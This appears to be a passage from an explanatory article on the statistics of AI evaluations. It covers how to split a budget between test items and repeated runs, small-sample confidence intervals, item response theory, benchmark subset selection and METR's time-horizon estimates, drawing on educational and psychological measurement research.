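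The generalizability coefficient for one task on one occasion was 0.04, partly because the pupils were similar and most did well, with an average score of about 4.5 out of 6. If each pupil had time for ten attempts, the error variance calculated from the published variance components would be about 0.21 for ten different tasks, compared with 0.45 for two tasks done five times each. Both figures are rough because they are based on only 26 pupils and two tasks.

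Shavelson and colleagues also analysed five datasets in which each person did each task once. In the military tasks, for example, Marine Corps riflemen installed a field telephone and Navy machinist's mates read engine gauges.

| Data | Variance from person-by-task interaction | Coefficient with one task | Tasks needed for about 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| School science | 82% | 0.15 | 23 |
| School mathematics | 49% | 0.21 | 15 |
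| California science assessment | 48% | 0.32 | 8 |
| Navy machinist's mates | 60% | 0.19 | 17 |
| Marine Corps riflemen | 55% | 0.12 | 35 |

The Spearman-Brown formula gives almost the same number of tasks for the first four rows, but about 29 for the riflemen.

Some supporters of the new exams replied that the tasks were too different from one another. But pupils' relative success also varied between six versions of a single task, in which they connected a circuit to a closed box to work out what was inside. Shavelson and colleagues add that making tasks more alike could make them less representative of the subject.

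Cronbach and three colleagues raised a better objection in 1997. As *Note On Sources of Sampling Variability in Science Performance Assessments* explains, if pupils do each task only once, the person-by-task interaction can't be separated from variation between occasions. The results from May and October support this. A study with one occasion would have attributed both large components, 91% of the variance, to the interaction between pupils and tasks, although about two thirds of that was specific to the occasion. An AI evaluation with one run per item has the same problem. The objection doesn't change how many tasks an exam needs if pupils do each one once, but it means repeating tasks would help more than the table suggests.

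Testing more people did not make up for having too few tasks. To rank schools in the California assessment with a coefficient of about 0.80, examiners would need either 10 tasks with 25 pupils per school or 5 tasks with 100 pupils per school. The published variance components imply that with three tasks the coefficient could not exceed about 0.72, however many pupils took part, because some schools do better on certain tasks.

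### Patient cases in medical examinations

Medical educators use the term *case specificity* for a similar pattern, in which a doctor's or student's performance on one patient case is a poor guide to their performance on the next. The idea goes back to research on diagnosis by Arthur Elstein, Lee Shulman and Sarah Sprafka in the 1970s. One explanation is that success depends more on knowledge of the particular disease than on general skill at solving medical problems.

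By the Spearman-Brown formula, an exam needs about 10 cases to reach a reliability of 0.80 if scores on two cases correlate at 0.3, and 36 if they correlate at 0.1. Many medical schools now send students round a circuit of short stations, each with a different patient or task, to cover more cases than one long examination of a single patient would in the same time.

### The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy

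Suppose a psychologist wants to know whether people remember concrete words, such as "table", better than abstract ones, such as "justice". Fifty people study 20 words of each kind. The psychologist calculates each person's average recall for each kind and tests whether the difference is consistent across people. If the concrete list happens to include several very memorable words, nearly everyone will do better on it. The difference will be statistically significant, and it will appear again if another fifty people are tested on the same words, even if concrete words in general are no easier to remember.

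Clark (1973) named this mistake in *The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*. The levels of a *random factor* are a sample from a larger set, while the levels of a *fixed factor* are the only ones of interest. The psychologist in the example treats people as random and words as fixed, but draws a conclusion about words in general. An AI evaluator makes the same mistake by reporting benchmark accuracy as generalized accuracy.

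Clark's remedy was min F′, a statistic that combines a test across people (F₁) with a test across words (F₂). Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated experiments with no real effect. In extreme cases, each test on its own produced false positives at ten or more times the intended rate. Min F′ avoided this inflation, but it was very conservative when the items differed little.

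*Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2012) found that researchers still seldom took the choice of stimuli into account, nearly forty years after Clark's paper. For example, social psychologists often draw conclusions about whole ethnic groups from photographs of faces. The paper recommends mixed models, regressions that treat both people and stimuli as random. NIST's generalized linear mixed model for AI benchmarks belongs to the same family.

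### A ceiling on statistical power

Many researchers assume that adding participants will eventually bring statistical power, the chance of detecting a real effect, close to 100%. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, show why this is often false. Suppose N people each respond to the same n stimuli, half of one kind and half of the other, as in the word experiment. If the true difference between the two kinds is D, the test statistic will on average be about

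t ≈ D / ( 2√[ σ²_S/n + σ²_P/N + σ²_E/(nN) ] ).

Here σ²_S measures how much stimuli of the same kind differ, σ²_P measures how much the effect differs from person to person, and σ²_E is the remaining variation in single responses. Adding people shrinks the second and third terms but leaves σ²_S/n unchanged. As the number of people grows, t therefore levels off at D√n/(2σ_S), and power levels off too.

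Judd and colleagues plot four cases in which the true difference is half a standard deviation, which psychologists usually call a medium effect. At the usual 5% significance level, the formula gives these ceilings for an unlimited number of participants:

| Number of stimuli | Stimuli account for 10% of variance | Stimuli account for 30% of variance |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 47% | 19% |
| 32 | 99% | 70% |

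Small sets of stimuli are common. Judd and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of one research area in which the average study had 80 participants but only 12 targets for them to respond to.

In an AI evaluation, repeated runs take the place of people. The formula is simpler than for people because runs of the same model have no lasting differences between them, so σ²_P is zero. If an evaluator uses four biology tasks and four chemistry tasks to find out which subject a model is better at, the first or second column of figures may apply, depending on how much tasks within a subject differ. Either way, the evaluator would probably miss a medium-sized difference, even with a million runs per task.

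Judd and colleagues suggest giving different people different stimuli. If 30 people respond 15 times each, they can all see the same 15 stimuli, or each can see their own 15, which takes 450 stimuli in total. For the same number of responses per person, giving each person their own stimuli is always more powerful when stimuli vary. If 450 stimuli are too many to produce, the researcher can split the people into three groups and give each group its own 15.

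The same reasoning applies to replication. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* argues that a replication should use new stimuli as well as new people, and often more stimuli than the original. A second laboratory that reruns a ten-item AI test on the same ten items can detect errors in how the test was run, but it can't rule out that the first result was due to a chance choice of items.

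### Clark's critics

Many psychologists who accepted Clark's argument ran the two separate tests, F₁ and F₂, and claimed an effect if both were significant, instead of using min F′. Raaijmakers, Schrijnemakers and Gremmen (1999), in *How to deal with "The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"*, show that this rule produces too many false positives. Min F′ equals F₁F₂/(F₁ + F₂), so if F₁ and F₂ are both 5, which is significant in a typical experiment, min F′ is only 2.5, which is not.

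They also argue that the right analysis depends on the experiment's design. Clark's correction is for experiments in which each condition has its own random set of words. But researchers often match the words in the two conditions for frequency and length, or counterbalance them. In a counterbalanced memory experiment on the effect of noise, half the people study a given word in noise and the other half study it in silence. A memorable word then raises the scores in both conditions, so much of the problem Clark described disappears.

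Counterbalancing removes only some of the variation between words. In Judd and colleagues' formula for this design, differences in how memorable the words are drop out, but differences in how strongly noise affects each word remain, divided by the number of words. The power ceiling disappears only if noise affects every word equally. *A further look at the "the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"* (2003) discusses the difficult case, in which only some of the items show the effect.

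Running two AI models on the same items has the same benefit and limit, because ω², the variance of the gap between them, does not cancel. When ω² is small, as in Wang's data on SWE-bench Verified, the critics are right that a few items can be enough. But an evaluator still needs data from a good number of items to know that ω² is small.

Researchers can also reduce the variance by choosing more uniform stimuli. In studies of faces, for example, they often edit the photographs to remove facial hair. Judd and colleagues point out that the results then apply only to faces edited this way.

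### Few people and many trials

In the 19th century, Hermann Ebbinghaus worked out how quickly people forget by testing only himself. Gustav Fechner also tested only himself in much of his work on how sensation relates to the stimulus that causes it. Smith and Little (2018), in *Small is beautiful*, note that both sets of results have held up for more than a century, but concede that a few famous successes don't show that small studies are usually right. Their broader evidence comes from vision science, where papers often report two or three observers, some of them members of the laboratory. In their reading, the field has not had the replication failures seen in social and cognitive psychology.

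In a *small-N design*, researchers collect many observations from each of a few people. They treat each person as a complete experiment, so a study of four people is one experiment with three replications. They want to know whether the same relationship appears in each person, rather than to estimate a population average.

Smith and Little attribute the success of vision science to three practices:

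- Researchers measure precise quantities, such as the contrast at which an observer can just detect a pattern.
- They test mathematical models that predict performance across many conditions.
- They reduce differences between people by using practised observers and adjusting the stimulus to each observer's own threshold.

People then tend to give similar results, because the experiment isolates a mechanism that they share.

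Smith and Little compared the two approaches by simulating a response-time experiment with four people and 400 trials per person in each of four conditions. They varied how many of the four people showed an interaction between two experimental factors. Separate tests of each person detected the interaction more than 90% of the time in those who had it. A standard analysis of the group's averages did as well only when all four people had it. When one person lacked it, the group analysis detected it about 30% of the time, and when two or more lacked it, the analysis hardly ever detected it.

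The group analysis, however, estimates an average effect in a population, and four people who differ this much provide little information about that average. The simulation supports using the small-N design for a different question, which is what happens in each of these four people. Smith and Little themselves recommend larger samples for estimating population parameters, and for cases where measuring people changes the behaviour being studied or where each person can provide only limited data.

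### Do test items meet the conditions?

In an evaluation with a few items and many runs, the items correspond to the people in a small-N design, and the runs correspond to trials. People remember earlier attempts, improve with practice and get tired, so Smith and Little restrict the design to experiments without strong carry-over between trials. A pupil who has found out which paper towel is the most absorbent cannot attempt the task again as if it were new. AI evaluators can avoid this problem by starting every run of a model from the same state, with no record of earlier runs, so they can repeat even a long puzzle hundreds of times. This requires resetting the test environment, clearing any stored notes and avoiding cached answers.

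Repeated runs can therefore measure an item's success rate very precisely. But success rates vary more across items than visual thresholds do across practised observers. In METR's data, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near its time horizon and always failed on another third. Vision scientists would have little reason to generalize from three observers if observers differed this much.

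METR's time horizon looks like a threshold in vision science, with task length in place of contrast. Raising a pattern's contrast makes it easier for any one observer to see, and practised observers have similar thresholds. Task length predicts difficulty much less precisely, as GPT-5's results show. So estimating a time horizon takes many tasks, while a vision scientist can estimate an observer's threshold from one kind of pattern.

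A small-N design is better suited to testing whether a change to the model or its conditions has the same effect on different items. Suppose an evaluator tests whether a larger token budget helps a model by running each of ten items 400 times with the old budget and 400 times with the new one. The standard error of the difference on a single item is then at most 3.5 percentage points, so each item serves as a separate, sensitive experiment. If the success rate rises on nine of the ten items, chance is an unlikely explanation, because a change with no effect would produce a split at least this uneven, in either direction, only about 2% of the time.

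The evaluator would have to choose items that the model solves only some of the time, much as vision scientists set a stimulus near each observer's threshold. Scores can't improve on items that the model always solves, and it may need more than a larger budget to solve those it always fails. Choosing borderline items makes the experiment more sensitive, but the average score on the ten items then doesn't show how often the model succeeds on the wider class. Having only ten items also limits the conclusion about the budget. If they are a random sample of borderline items and nine clearly improve, the 95% confidence interval for the share of such items that the larger budget helps runs from about 55% to nearly 100%.

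## How should a budget be divided between items and runs?

If only runs cost money, an evaluator who wants to estimate generalized accuracy should run each item once, because a run on a new item reduces both the item term and the run term of the variance. But new items usually cost money too, because someone has to write each task, confirm that it has a solution and check that the grader accepts correct answers. An agent task may also need a simulated network or a working copy of some software. If an item costs much more than a run, running each item several times can give a more precise estimate for the same budget.

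### The optimal number of runs

Let C_item be the cost of making and checking an item, and C_run the cost of one run. An item with r runs costs C_item + rC_run, so a budget B buys B/(C_item + rC_run) items. Putting this number into the variance formula gives

Var(score) = (σ²_b + σ²_w/r)(C_item + rC_run) / B.

Multiplying out the brackets gives four terms, and only two of them depend on r. One is rσ²_bC_run, which grows with r, and the other is σ²_wC_item/r, which shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, so the optimal number of runs per item is

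r* = √[ (σ²_w/σ²_b) × (C_item/C_run) ].

The budget doesn't appear in this formula, so an evaluator with twice the money should buy twice as many items and run each one the same number of times.

Suppose the budget is $60,000, an item costs $1,000 and a run costs $10. With the variances from the earlier 400-run example (σ²_b = 0.175 and σ²_w = 0.075), r* is √(0.43 × 100), or about 6.5.

| Runs per item | Items the budget buys | Standard error for generalized accuracy |
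|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59 | 6.5 points |
| 3 | 58 | 5.9 points |
| 6 | 56 | 5.8 points |
| 20 | 50 | 6.0 points |
| 50 | 40 | 6.6 points |

The curve is very flat near its minimum. Anywhere from 3 to 20 runs per item gives a standard error within about a quarter of a point of the lowest possible, so the evaluator doesn't need to know the costs or the variances precisely. Even 50 runs per item give about the same standard error as one.

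The optimal number of runs per item falls a long way, to about two, if each run is a long agent session that costs $100. It also falls if the evaluator plans to test many models on the same items. With 20 models, each extra run per item means paying for 20 runs, and the optimum for the same total budget is about 1.5.

Comparing two models on the same items favors more runs per item, because pairing cancels most of the variation between items but leaves the run noise. In the earlier paired example, the gap between the models' success rates varied little from item to item (ω² = 0.01). At $1,000 per item and $10 per run, the best plan is then about 27 runs per item for each model. With a total budget of $60,000 for both models, this plan gives a standard error of 2.0 points for the difference, compared with 2.6 for six runs per item and 5.3 for one.

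Zhou and colleagues apply the formula to their LeetCode data, where σ²_w/σ²_b is about 0.28. The optimal number of runs per problem is then 0.53 × √(C_item/C_run), so their five runs would be optimal if a problem cost 88 times as much as a run. They conclude that repetition is worthwhile once a problem costs more than about 3.5 runs, which is where r* passes 1. But the number of runs must be whole, and by the same formula a second run on every problem lowers the variance for a fixed budget only if a problem costs more than about 7 runs.

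Zhou and colleagues also found that the width of the confidence interval is not very sensitive to the number of runs per item. If items cost ten times as much as in the case where five runs are optimal, the best number would be about 16, but using five would widen the interval by only 1.3%. If items cost a tenth as much, using five would widen it by 9%. They call the formula illustrative because it assumes that all items cost the same and all runs cost the same.

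### From a claim to a design

Before applying any formula, the evaluator has to state what claim the result should support and how precise the result needs to be. In the example, the best number of runs per item is six or seven for estimating one model's generalized accuracy and 27 for a comparison. If the claim concerns only a fixed list of existing items, the evaluator needs no new items and can use the whole budget for runs.

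The next step is to estimate σ²_b and σ²_w from a pilot that runs a random sample of items two or three times each. If the items come in related groups, such as several questions about one text, Miller advises sampling whole groups. To test how well such a pilot works, Zhou and colleagues estimated the intraclass correlation ρ from half of their problems and compared it with the value from the other half. The average error was 0.09 to 0.11 with two or three runs per problem, and still 0.08 with all five runs, because the two halves contained different problems.

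An error of that size matters little for the choice of r. If the pilot in the $60,000 example put ρ at 0.6 or 0.8 instead of the true 0.7, the evaluator would choose eight or five runs per item, and the standard error would still be 5.8 points. Zhou and colleagues see being able to estimate these variances as the main reason to repeat runs on their benchmark, since the gain in precision is so small.

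The two variances also limit what repetition can achieve. In the example, a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 5 points for generalized accuracy requires about 385 items with one run each, and still requires 269 items with unlimited runs. At $1,000 per item, a $60,000 budget covers at most 60 items, so the evaluator needs either more money or a more modest claim.

For a comparison, the corresponding calculation is a *power analysis*, which finds the number of items needed to detect a difference of a given size. Miller's formula is

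n = (z_{α/2} + z_β)² × (ω² + σ²_A/r + σ²_B/r) / δ²,

where δ is the smallest difference worth detecting. The first bracket is 1.96 + 0.84 for a test at the 5% significance level that detects a true difference of δ 80% of the time. In the paired example, detecting a 5-point difference takes 503 items with one run per model, but only 79 items with ten runs per model. At the prices above, the first plan costs about $513,000 and the second about $95,000.

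In an example without run noise, Miller calculates that detecting a 3-point difference between two models takes 969 questions, and suggests that new tests should have at least 1,000. Correcting ω² from 1/9 to 1/12, as before, reduces the 969 to 727.

### Spending the rest of the budget

After the pilot, an evaluator estimating a single model's generalized accuracy should usually add items until they run out or become too expensive. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* gives an example with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. In a pilot on 30 items, differences between items accounted for about 80% of the variance, so the plan was to add the other 170 available items first and then new wordings of the prompt. This roughly halved the error. When items were added but only one prompt was used, the error stopped falling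 once the items ran out.

On a fixed benchmark, one run per item already gives a fair estimate of the score, but a few repeats can still be useful. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, consider 880 coding tasks with five planned runs each and a budget for 1,100 of the 4,400 runs. They run every task once and 220 randomly chosen tasks a second time. If the two runs on those tasks nearly always agree, the skipped runs would probably have agreed too, which justifies a narrower confidence interval than one run per task would allow.

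Cheng and colleagues tested the plan on recorded results from the benchmark LiveCodeBench. In 15 of 16 model configurations, its intervals were narrower on average than those from drawing 1,100 of the 4,400 runs at random, and the median reduction was 30.6%. Random drawing leaves about a quarter of the tasks untried, so part of the gain probably comes from covering every task rather than from the repeats.

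An evaluator can also decide during the test when to stop sampling. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes software from AISI that stops sampling an item, or a whole group of items, when the estimate is precise enough or further runs have almost stopped improving it. In nine trials with about 200 items and ten planned runs each, the rule would have saved 57% to 97% of the runs. The scores differed from those of the full test by 0.6 points on average and 2.2 at most. The comparison used the same items throughout, so it shows that many runs added little, but it doesn't show that 200 items were enough.

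Stopping early is riskier when successes are rare, since the first success might have come on the next run. To delay stopping in such cases, Pilditch's software treats the uncertainty interval as five times its actual width when the estimated success rate is below 1%. This safeguard was never triggered in the nine trials, where the lowest score was about 5%, so Pilditch tested it separately.

### Official advice

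The July 2026 guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends several of the same steps. It advises evaluators to define their objective first, use power analysis where possible to choose the number of items, run several trials per item and consider a small pilot before the full test. It gives no formula for dividing the budget and no recommended number of trials.

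The guidance recommends several trials "to reduce uncertainty and quantify sampling variation". Quantifying sampling variation is always a good reason to repeat items. But the guidance is mainly for evaluators who use existing benchmarks, where running a new item often costs no more than repeating an old one. In that case, evaluators who want to reduce uncertainty should run any untried items before repeating old ones.

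The network's advice on tuning affects the budget even more. Evaluators often adjust prompts and settings to bring out a model's full ability, which is called *elicitation*. If they tune on the same items they use for the reported score, that score may be too high. As a starting point, the network suggests using 70–80% of the items for tuning and the other 20–30% for the reported score.

In the $60,000 example, that would leave about 14 of the 56 items for the final score and double its standard error from 5.8 to 11.6 points. The network calls these percentages a rule of thumb and notes that a large set needs a smaller share for tuning. An evaluator with a few expensive items might do better to tune on cheaper tasks of a similar kind.

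The guidance leaves open whether cheaper versions of evaluations count as good practice, and which items evaluators should prioritize when money is short.

### Choosing items instead of adding them

Some items reveal more about a model than others. If nearly every model solves an item, one more success on it says little about the model being tested. *Item response theory* makes this precise. The Rasch model, introduced earlier, describes each item only by its difficulty. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) uses a *two-parameter model*, which also gives each item a *discrimination*, a measure of how sharply the chance of success rises with ability:

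P = 1 / (1 + exp[−a(θ − b)]).

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty and a is its discrimination. When ability equals difficulty, P is one half. An item's *Fisher information*, a²P(1 − P), measures how much we can learn about θ from one result. If two items have the same discrimination, one that the model has a 50% chance of solving is therefore about five times as informative as one that it has a 95% chance of solving. At a given P, doubling the discrimination makes an item four times as informative.

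*Computerized adaptive testing* uses this formula to choose items during the test. The evaluator first estimates a and b for every item from the results of earlier models. The test starts from a rough estimate of the new model's ability, then repeatedly gives the model the most informative item and updates the estimate. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) applies this procedure to safety benchmarks. Because the chosen items are near the model's limit, its raw success rate tends towards one half whatever its ability. The evaluator therefore has to report the estimated ability, and its accuracy depends on how well a and b were estimated.

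Adaptive testing can greatly reduce the budget needed for a rough ranking. In *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026), an adaptive method used 2% of the full evaluation budget, and its ranking agreed with the full one at a Kendall's τ of 0.75, compared with 0.62 for random items. This means the adaptive method put about one in eight pairs of models in the wrong order, while random items did so for about one in five.

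Other methods select one small subset for all models and use it to predict each model's score on the full benchmark. The widely used tinyBenchmarks, for example, provides subsets of 100 items. It groups items with similar parameters, picks a representative from each group, and uses the two-parameter model to estimate how a new model would do on the rest.

Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, use a simpler method. They choose questions that are each informative about the total score but don't duplicate one another, then predict the total with a regression fitted to earlier models' results. With 30 earlier models and pass/fail questions, this predicted scores more accurately than tinyBenchmarks' method from as little as 5% of a benchmark.

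The choice of items may matter less than the prediction step. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, using 50 items per new model. When the new models resembled the earlier ones, choosing items at random and then fitting a regression beat most methods that selected items carefully. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026) also found that a good random subset, chosen using only five models' results, can compete with more elaborate selection methods.

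### When selected subsets fail

Zhang and colleagues then fitted each method to the weaker half of the models and predicted the scores of the top 30%, which is the case that matters most for new AI models. The table gives the average error in percentage points for some of the methods, again with 50 items.

| Method | New models similar to earlier ones | New models stronger than earlier ones |
|---|---|---|
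| Plain average over random items | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Random items and a regression | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Best of 10,000 random subsets and a regression | 2.7 | 12.8 |
| tinyBenchmarks' method | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| Random items with an adjusted average | 3.3 | 4.0 |

The regressions rely on which items go with a high total score among weak models, and that pattern may not hold for a strong one. A plain average doesn't use earlier models' results, so its error hardly changes. The method in the last row starts from the plain average and uses those results only to adjust for whether the sampled items look easier or harder than the rest. It beat the plain average on 18 of the 19 benchmarks, but its advantage fell from 12.6% with 50 items to 2.3% with 200.

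Bowyer and colleagues found a related problem with their own method, which tends to overestimate the weakest models and underestimate the strongest. They advise against using the subsets for models much better or worse than those used to select the questions, because such a model may pass or fail every question. Accuracy also depends on the range of earlier models. In *Learning More from Less* (2026), predictions from 50 items of the benchmark MMLU-Pro had an average error of 7.0 points when the method had learned only from strong models, 4.9 with only weak ones, and 4.3 with a mixture.

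Errors for individual models can be much larger than the average. *MINCE* (2026) reports that tinyBenchmarks' estimates for MMLU were off by 0.1 to 17.0 points, depending on the model, even though its developers had used results from about 296 models. *Coresets Before Score Sets* (2026) points out that a subset can predict the overall score almost perfectly and still get every separate capability wrong, by overstating some and understating others.

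Sampling more random items is often a reasonable alternative. Zhang and colleagues write that a plain average beats every other method if it gets twice as many items. Their averaged results support this for stronger new models, where the error was 3.1 points with 100 random items and 4.0 points with the best method on 50 items. The results don't support it for similar models, where the errors were 3.3 and 2.7 points, respectively.

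All these methods predict a score on the full benchmark, so even a perfect prediction leaves the uncertainty about the wider class of items the benchmark represents. They also need data from earlier models, usually results on the same items. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) relaxes that requirement by using responses that different models gave to different questions. But an evaluator who has just written new tasks has no earlier results on them and would have to run a range of other models first.

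## How should uncertainty be stated when few items matter?

When a test has few items, the usual confidence interval can be badly wrong, and evaluators need other ways to state their uncertainty. For a model that solves all ten items of a test, the usual formula gives a standard error of √(1 × 0/10), which is zero, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 100% to 100%. Yet a model that can solve only 90% of such items would still get all ten right about a third of the time.

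### Intervals for small samples

The usual confidence interval relies on the *central limit theorem* (CLT). Under this theorem, the average of many independent results approximately follows a bell-shaped normal distribution. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don’t Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that this approximation is fine for benchmarks with thousands of items but not for those with fewer than a few hundred. They found that the resulting intervals were usually much too narrow on small tests.

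Suppose a model solves 90% of a class of items, and an evaluator draws ten of them and runs each once. The usual 95% interval contains the true value in only 65% of such tests, mainly because a perfect score produces an interval of zero width. Larger tests have the same problem when the true rate is close to 0 or 100%. For a model that solves 98% of the class, the interval from 100 items contains the true value 87% of the time.

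The paper recommends replacing the usual interval with frequentist or Bayesian methods that are easy to compute. A standard frequentist choice is the *Wilson interval*, which contains every success rate p within 1.96 standard errors of the observed score. The standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), calculated from p instead of from the observed score.

A Bayesian analysis starts with a *prior*, a probability distribution that describes what the evaluator believes about the success rate before the test, and updates it with the results. Under a uniform prior, every rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely. With this prior, the updated distribution after k successes on n items is a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k + 1. The middle 95% of that distribution is a *credible interval*.

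| Score | Usual interval | Wilson interval | Credible interval, uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 100% to 100% | 72% to 100% | 72% to 100% |
| 9 of 10 | 71% to 109% | 60% to 98% | 59% to 98% |
| 5 of 10 | 19% to 81% | 24% to 76% | 23% to 77% |

In the example with a true rate of 90%, the Wilson interval contains the true value 93% of the time.

If the evaluator runs each item several times, the standard error comes from the scatter of the item averages. A few items give only a rough estimate of that scatter, so a 95% interval has to extend more than the usual 1.96 standard errors either side of the score. Student's t-distribution gives 2.26 for ten items and 3.18 for four. In the earlier plan with 4 items and 100 runs each, the standard error for generalized accuracy was 21 points. The interval therefore extends about 67 points either side of the score, so the evaluator knows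 almost nothing about the wider class after 400 runs.

The t-distribution doesn't help when every item gives the same result. If a model solves each of ten items on all 40 runs, the scatter between items is zero, so the interval has zero width. A reasonable solution is to count each item once, as a success, and use the Wilson interval for ten out of ten. This interval is for the share of the class that the model solves reliably, which could be as low as 72%.

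### Clustered standard errors

All these methods assume that the items are independent. Items in the same family, such as several questions about one text, tend to succeed or fail together. The *clustered standard error*, which Miller recommends for such tests, allows for this:

SE = (1/n) × √( Σ_families [ Σ_items (s_i − s̄) ]² ).

Here s_i is the result on item i and s̄ is the score. The inner sum adds the deviations from the score within one family before squaring. These deviations partly cancel if the items in the family are unrelated, but if the items succeed or fail together, the deviations have the same sign and the sum is large.

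If a test has 20 families of five items each, a model might solve every item in ten families and none in the other ten. The usual formula treats the results as 100 independent items and gives a standard error of 5 points. The clustered formula adds up the deviations from the mean within each family, which come to +2.5 or −2.5, and gives √(20 × 6.25)/100, or 11.2 points. This equals the standard error for 20 independent items, because the five items in each family all have the same result.

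The formula works well only with many families. If all the items belong to one family, the deviations sum to zero by definition, so the standard error is zero even though the evaluator has no information about other families. With a few families, the standard error still tends to be too small.

### The hierarchical bootstrap

Some results are not simple averages, and their standard errors have no convenient formula. METR's time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, is an example. A *bootstrap* estimates the uncertainty of such a result by redrawing the data many times and recalculating the result each time. A *hierarchical bootstrap* does this at several levels. METR has about 80 task families of 1 to 20 tasks each, and proceeds as follows:

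1. Draw families at random with replacement, as many as there are in the suite. Some appear more than once, and about 37% don't appear at all.
2. Within each drawn family, draw tasks with replacement.
3. Within each drawn task, draw runs with replacement.
4. Recalculate the time horizon from the redrawn data.

After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the recalculated horizons is the confidence interval.

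The claim an interval supports depends on which levels the evaluator redraws (families, items or runs). Suppose a test has 5 families of 4 items each, and the evaluator runs every item 20 times. Suppose also that differences between families contribute 0.10 to the variance of a single run, differences between items in the same family contribute 0.075, and chance in the run contributes 0.075.

| What the evaluator redraws | Standard error | What the error covers |
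|---|---|---|
| Runs | 1.4 points | Rerunning the same 20 items |
| Items and runs | about 9 points | New items, if items were unrelated |
| Families, items and runs | about 15 points | New items from new families |

Redrawing at every level makes the interval slightly too wide, because the observed success rates already contain run noise and step 3 adds more. In a test of unrelated items with six runs per item and the variances from the earlier 400-run example, the added noise increases the standard error by about 3%.

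A more serious limitation is that a bootstrap can redraw only the items in the test. If a model solved every item, every redraw gives 100%, and the interval again has zero width.

### Error bars that cover only the runs

Developers often run a whole benchmark several times and report the standard deviation of the scores, or the standard error of their average, as the error bar (first row of the table). This shows how much the score would change if they ran the same test again. As in the earlier AIME and Terminal-Bench examples, it leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of items.

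An interval that includes uncertainty from the choice of items can also be the wrong one for comparing two conditions that use the same items. METR had this problem when it moved from its own evaluation software, Vivaria, to the open-source framework Inspect. GPT-4o's time horizon was 9.2 minutes in Vivaria, with an interval from 4.2 to 18.1, and 6.0 minutes in Inspect, with an interval from 2.8 to 12.4. The intervals overlap heavily, but both reflect uncertainty about the choice of tasks, which were the same in Vivaria and Inspect. METR therefore also compared the scores task by task. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in Vivaria, probably because its scaffold suited them.

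### Priors and partial pooling

Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) note that one agent task can cost hundreds of dollars in tokens, which can limit how much data an evaluation produces. They designed *HiBayES*, a method and software package from AISI, to work even with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation.

HiBayES fits a regression for the log-odds of success, with separate effects for levels such as domains, subdomains and items. At each level, the effects come from a common distribution whose spread the method estimates from the data. As a result, it pulls each estimate towards the average of its group, and pulls hardest where there is little data. This is *partial pooling*. A simplified version on the scale of success rates shows how it works:

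estimate = w × (item's observed share) + (1 − w) × (average over items), with w = σ²_b / (σ²_b + σ²_w/r).

With the variances from the 400-run example and an average of 50%, w is 0.82 after two runs. If both runs succeed, the estimate for that item is 91% instead of 100%. After 40 successes in 40 runs, the estimate is above 99%.

Partial pooling uses results on some items to improve estimates for others, which is reasonable if the items are similar. It is less appropriate if a model is unusually strong on one item, because pulling that result towards the average would understate what the model can do on the item that may matter most.

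The method also requires priors, which can determine the conclusion when there is little data. Luettgau and colleagues discuss a hypothetical safety threshold of 25% correct answers and ask how an evaluator should treat scores of 24.9% and 25.1%. They argue that safety frameworks need probabilistic criteria, since a single score doesn't show how likely the model is to have crossed the threshold.

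Suppose a model solves 3 of 10 items. An evaluator who starts with a uniform prior would put the probability that the model's true success rate is above 25% at 71%. Another evaluator might expect a rate of about 20%, based on earlier models, and give that expectation the same weight as ten results (a beta distribution with parameters 2 and 8). That evaluator would put the probability at 47%, so the two would disagree, with the same data, on whether the rate is probably above 25%. With 120 successes on 400 items, both would put the probability at about 98% or 99%.

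Priors on the spread between items matter even more when there are few items. If the success rates of four items were normally distributed and known exactly, the 95% interval for the between-item variance would still run from 0.3 to 14 times the estimate. More runs per item wouldn't narrow it. The prior therefore largely determines the width of the interval for generalized accuracy.

Luettgau and colleagues acknowledge that analysts have discretion over the prior, but see an advantage in having to state assumptions openly. For that to help readers, an evaluator with fewer than 20 results should publish the prior and report the results under at least one other reasonable prior.

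### METR's time horizon

METR's estimates are a prominent case in which a few items largely determine a widely quoted number. Its current suite, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR makes about six to eight runs per task with each model and scores each run as a pass or a fail. It then fits a curve:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp[−β(ln h − ln t)]).

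Here t is the time a human expert takes to complete a task. The fitted values of h and β are those that make the model's results most probable, with less weight on each task from a large family. When t equals h, the predicted success rate is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β describes how quickly the predicted success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 80% time horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

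For Claude Opus 4.6, h was 11 hours 59 minutes, and the 80% horizon was about 1 hour 10 minutes. Those two numbers imply a shallow curve. The model would succeed on 98% of tasks that take a human one minute and 40% of tasks that take a human 24 hours.

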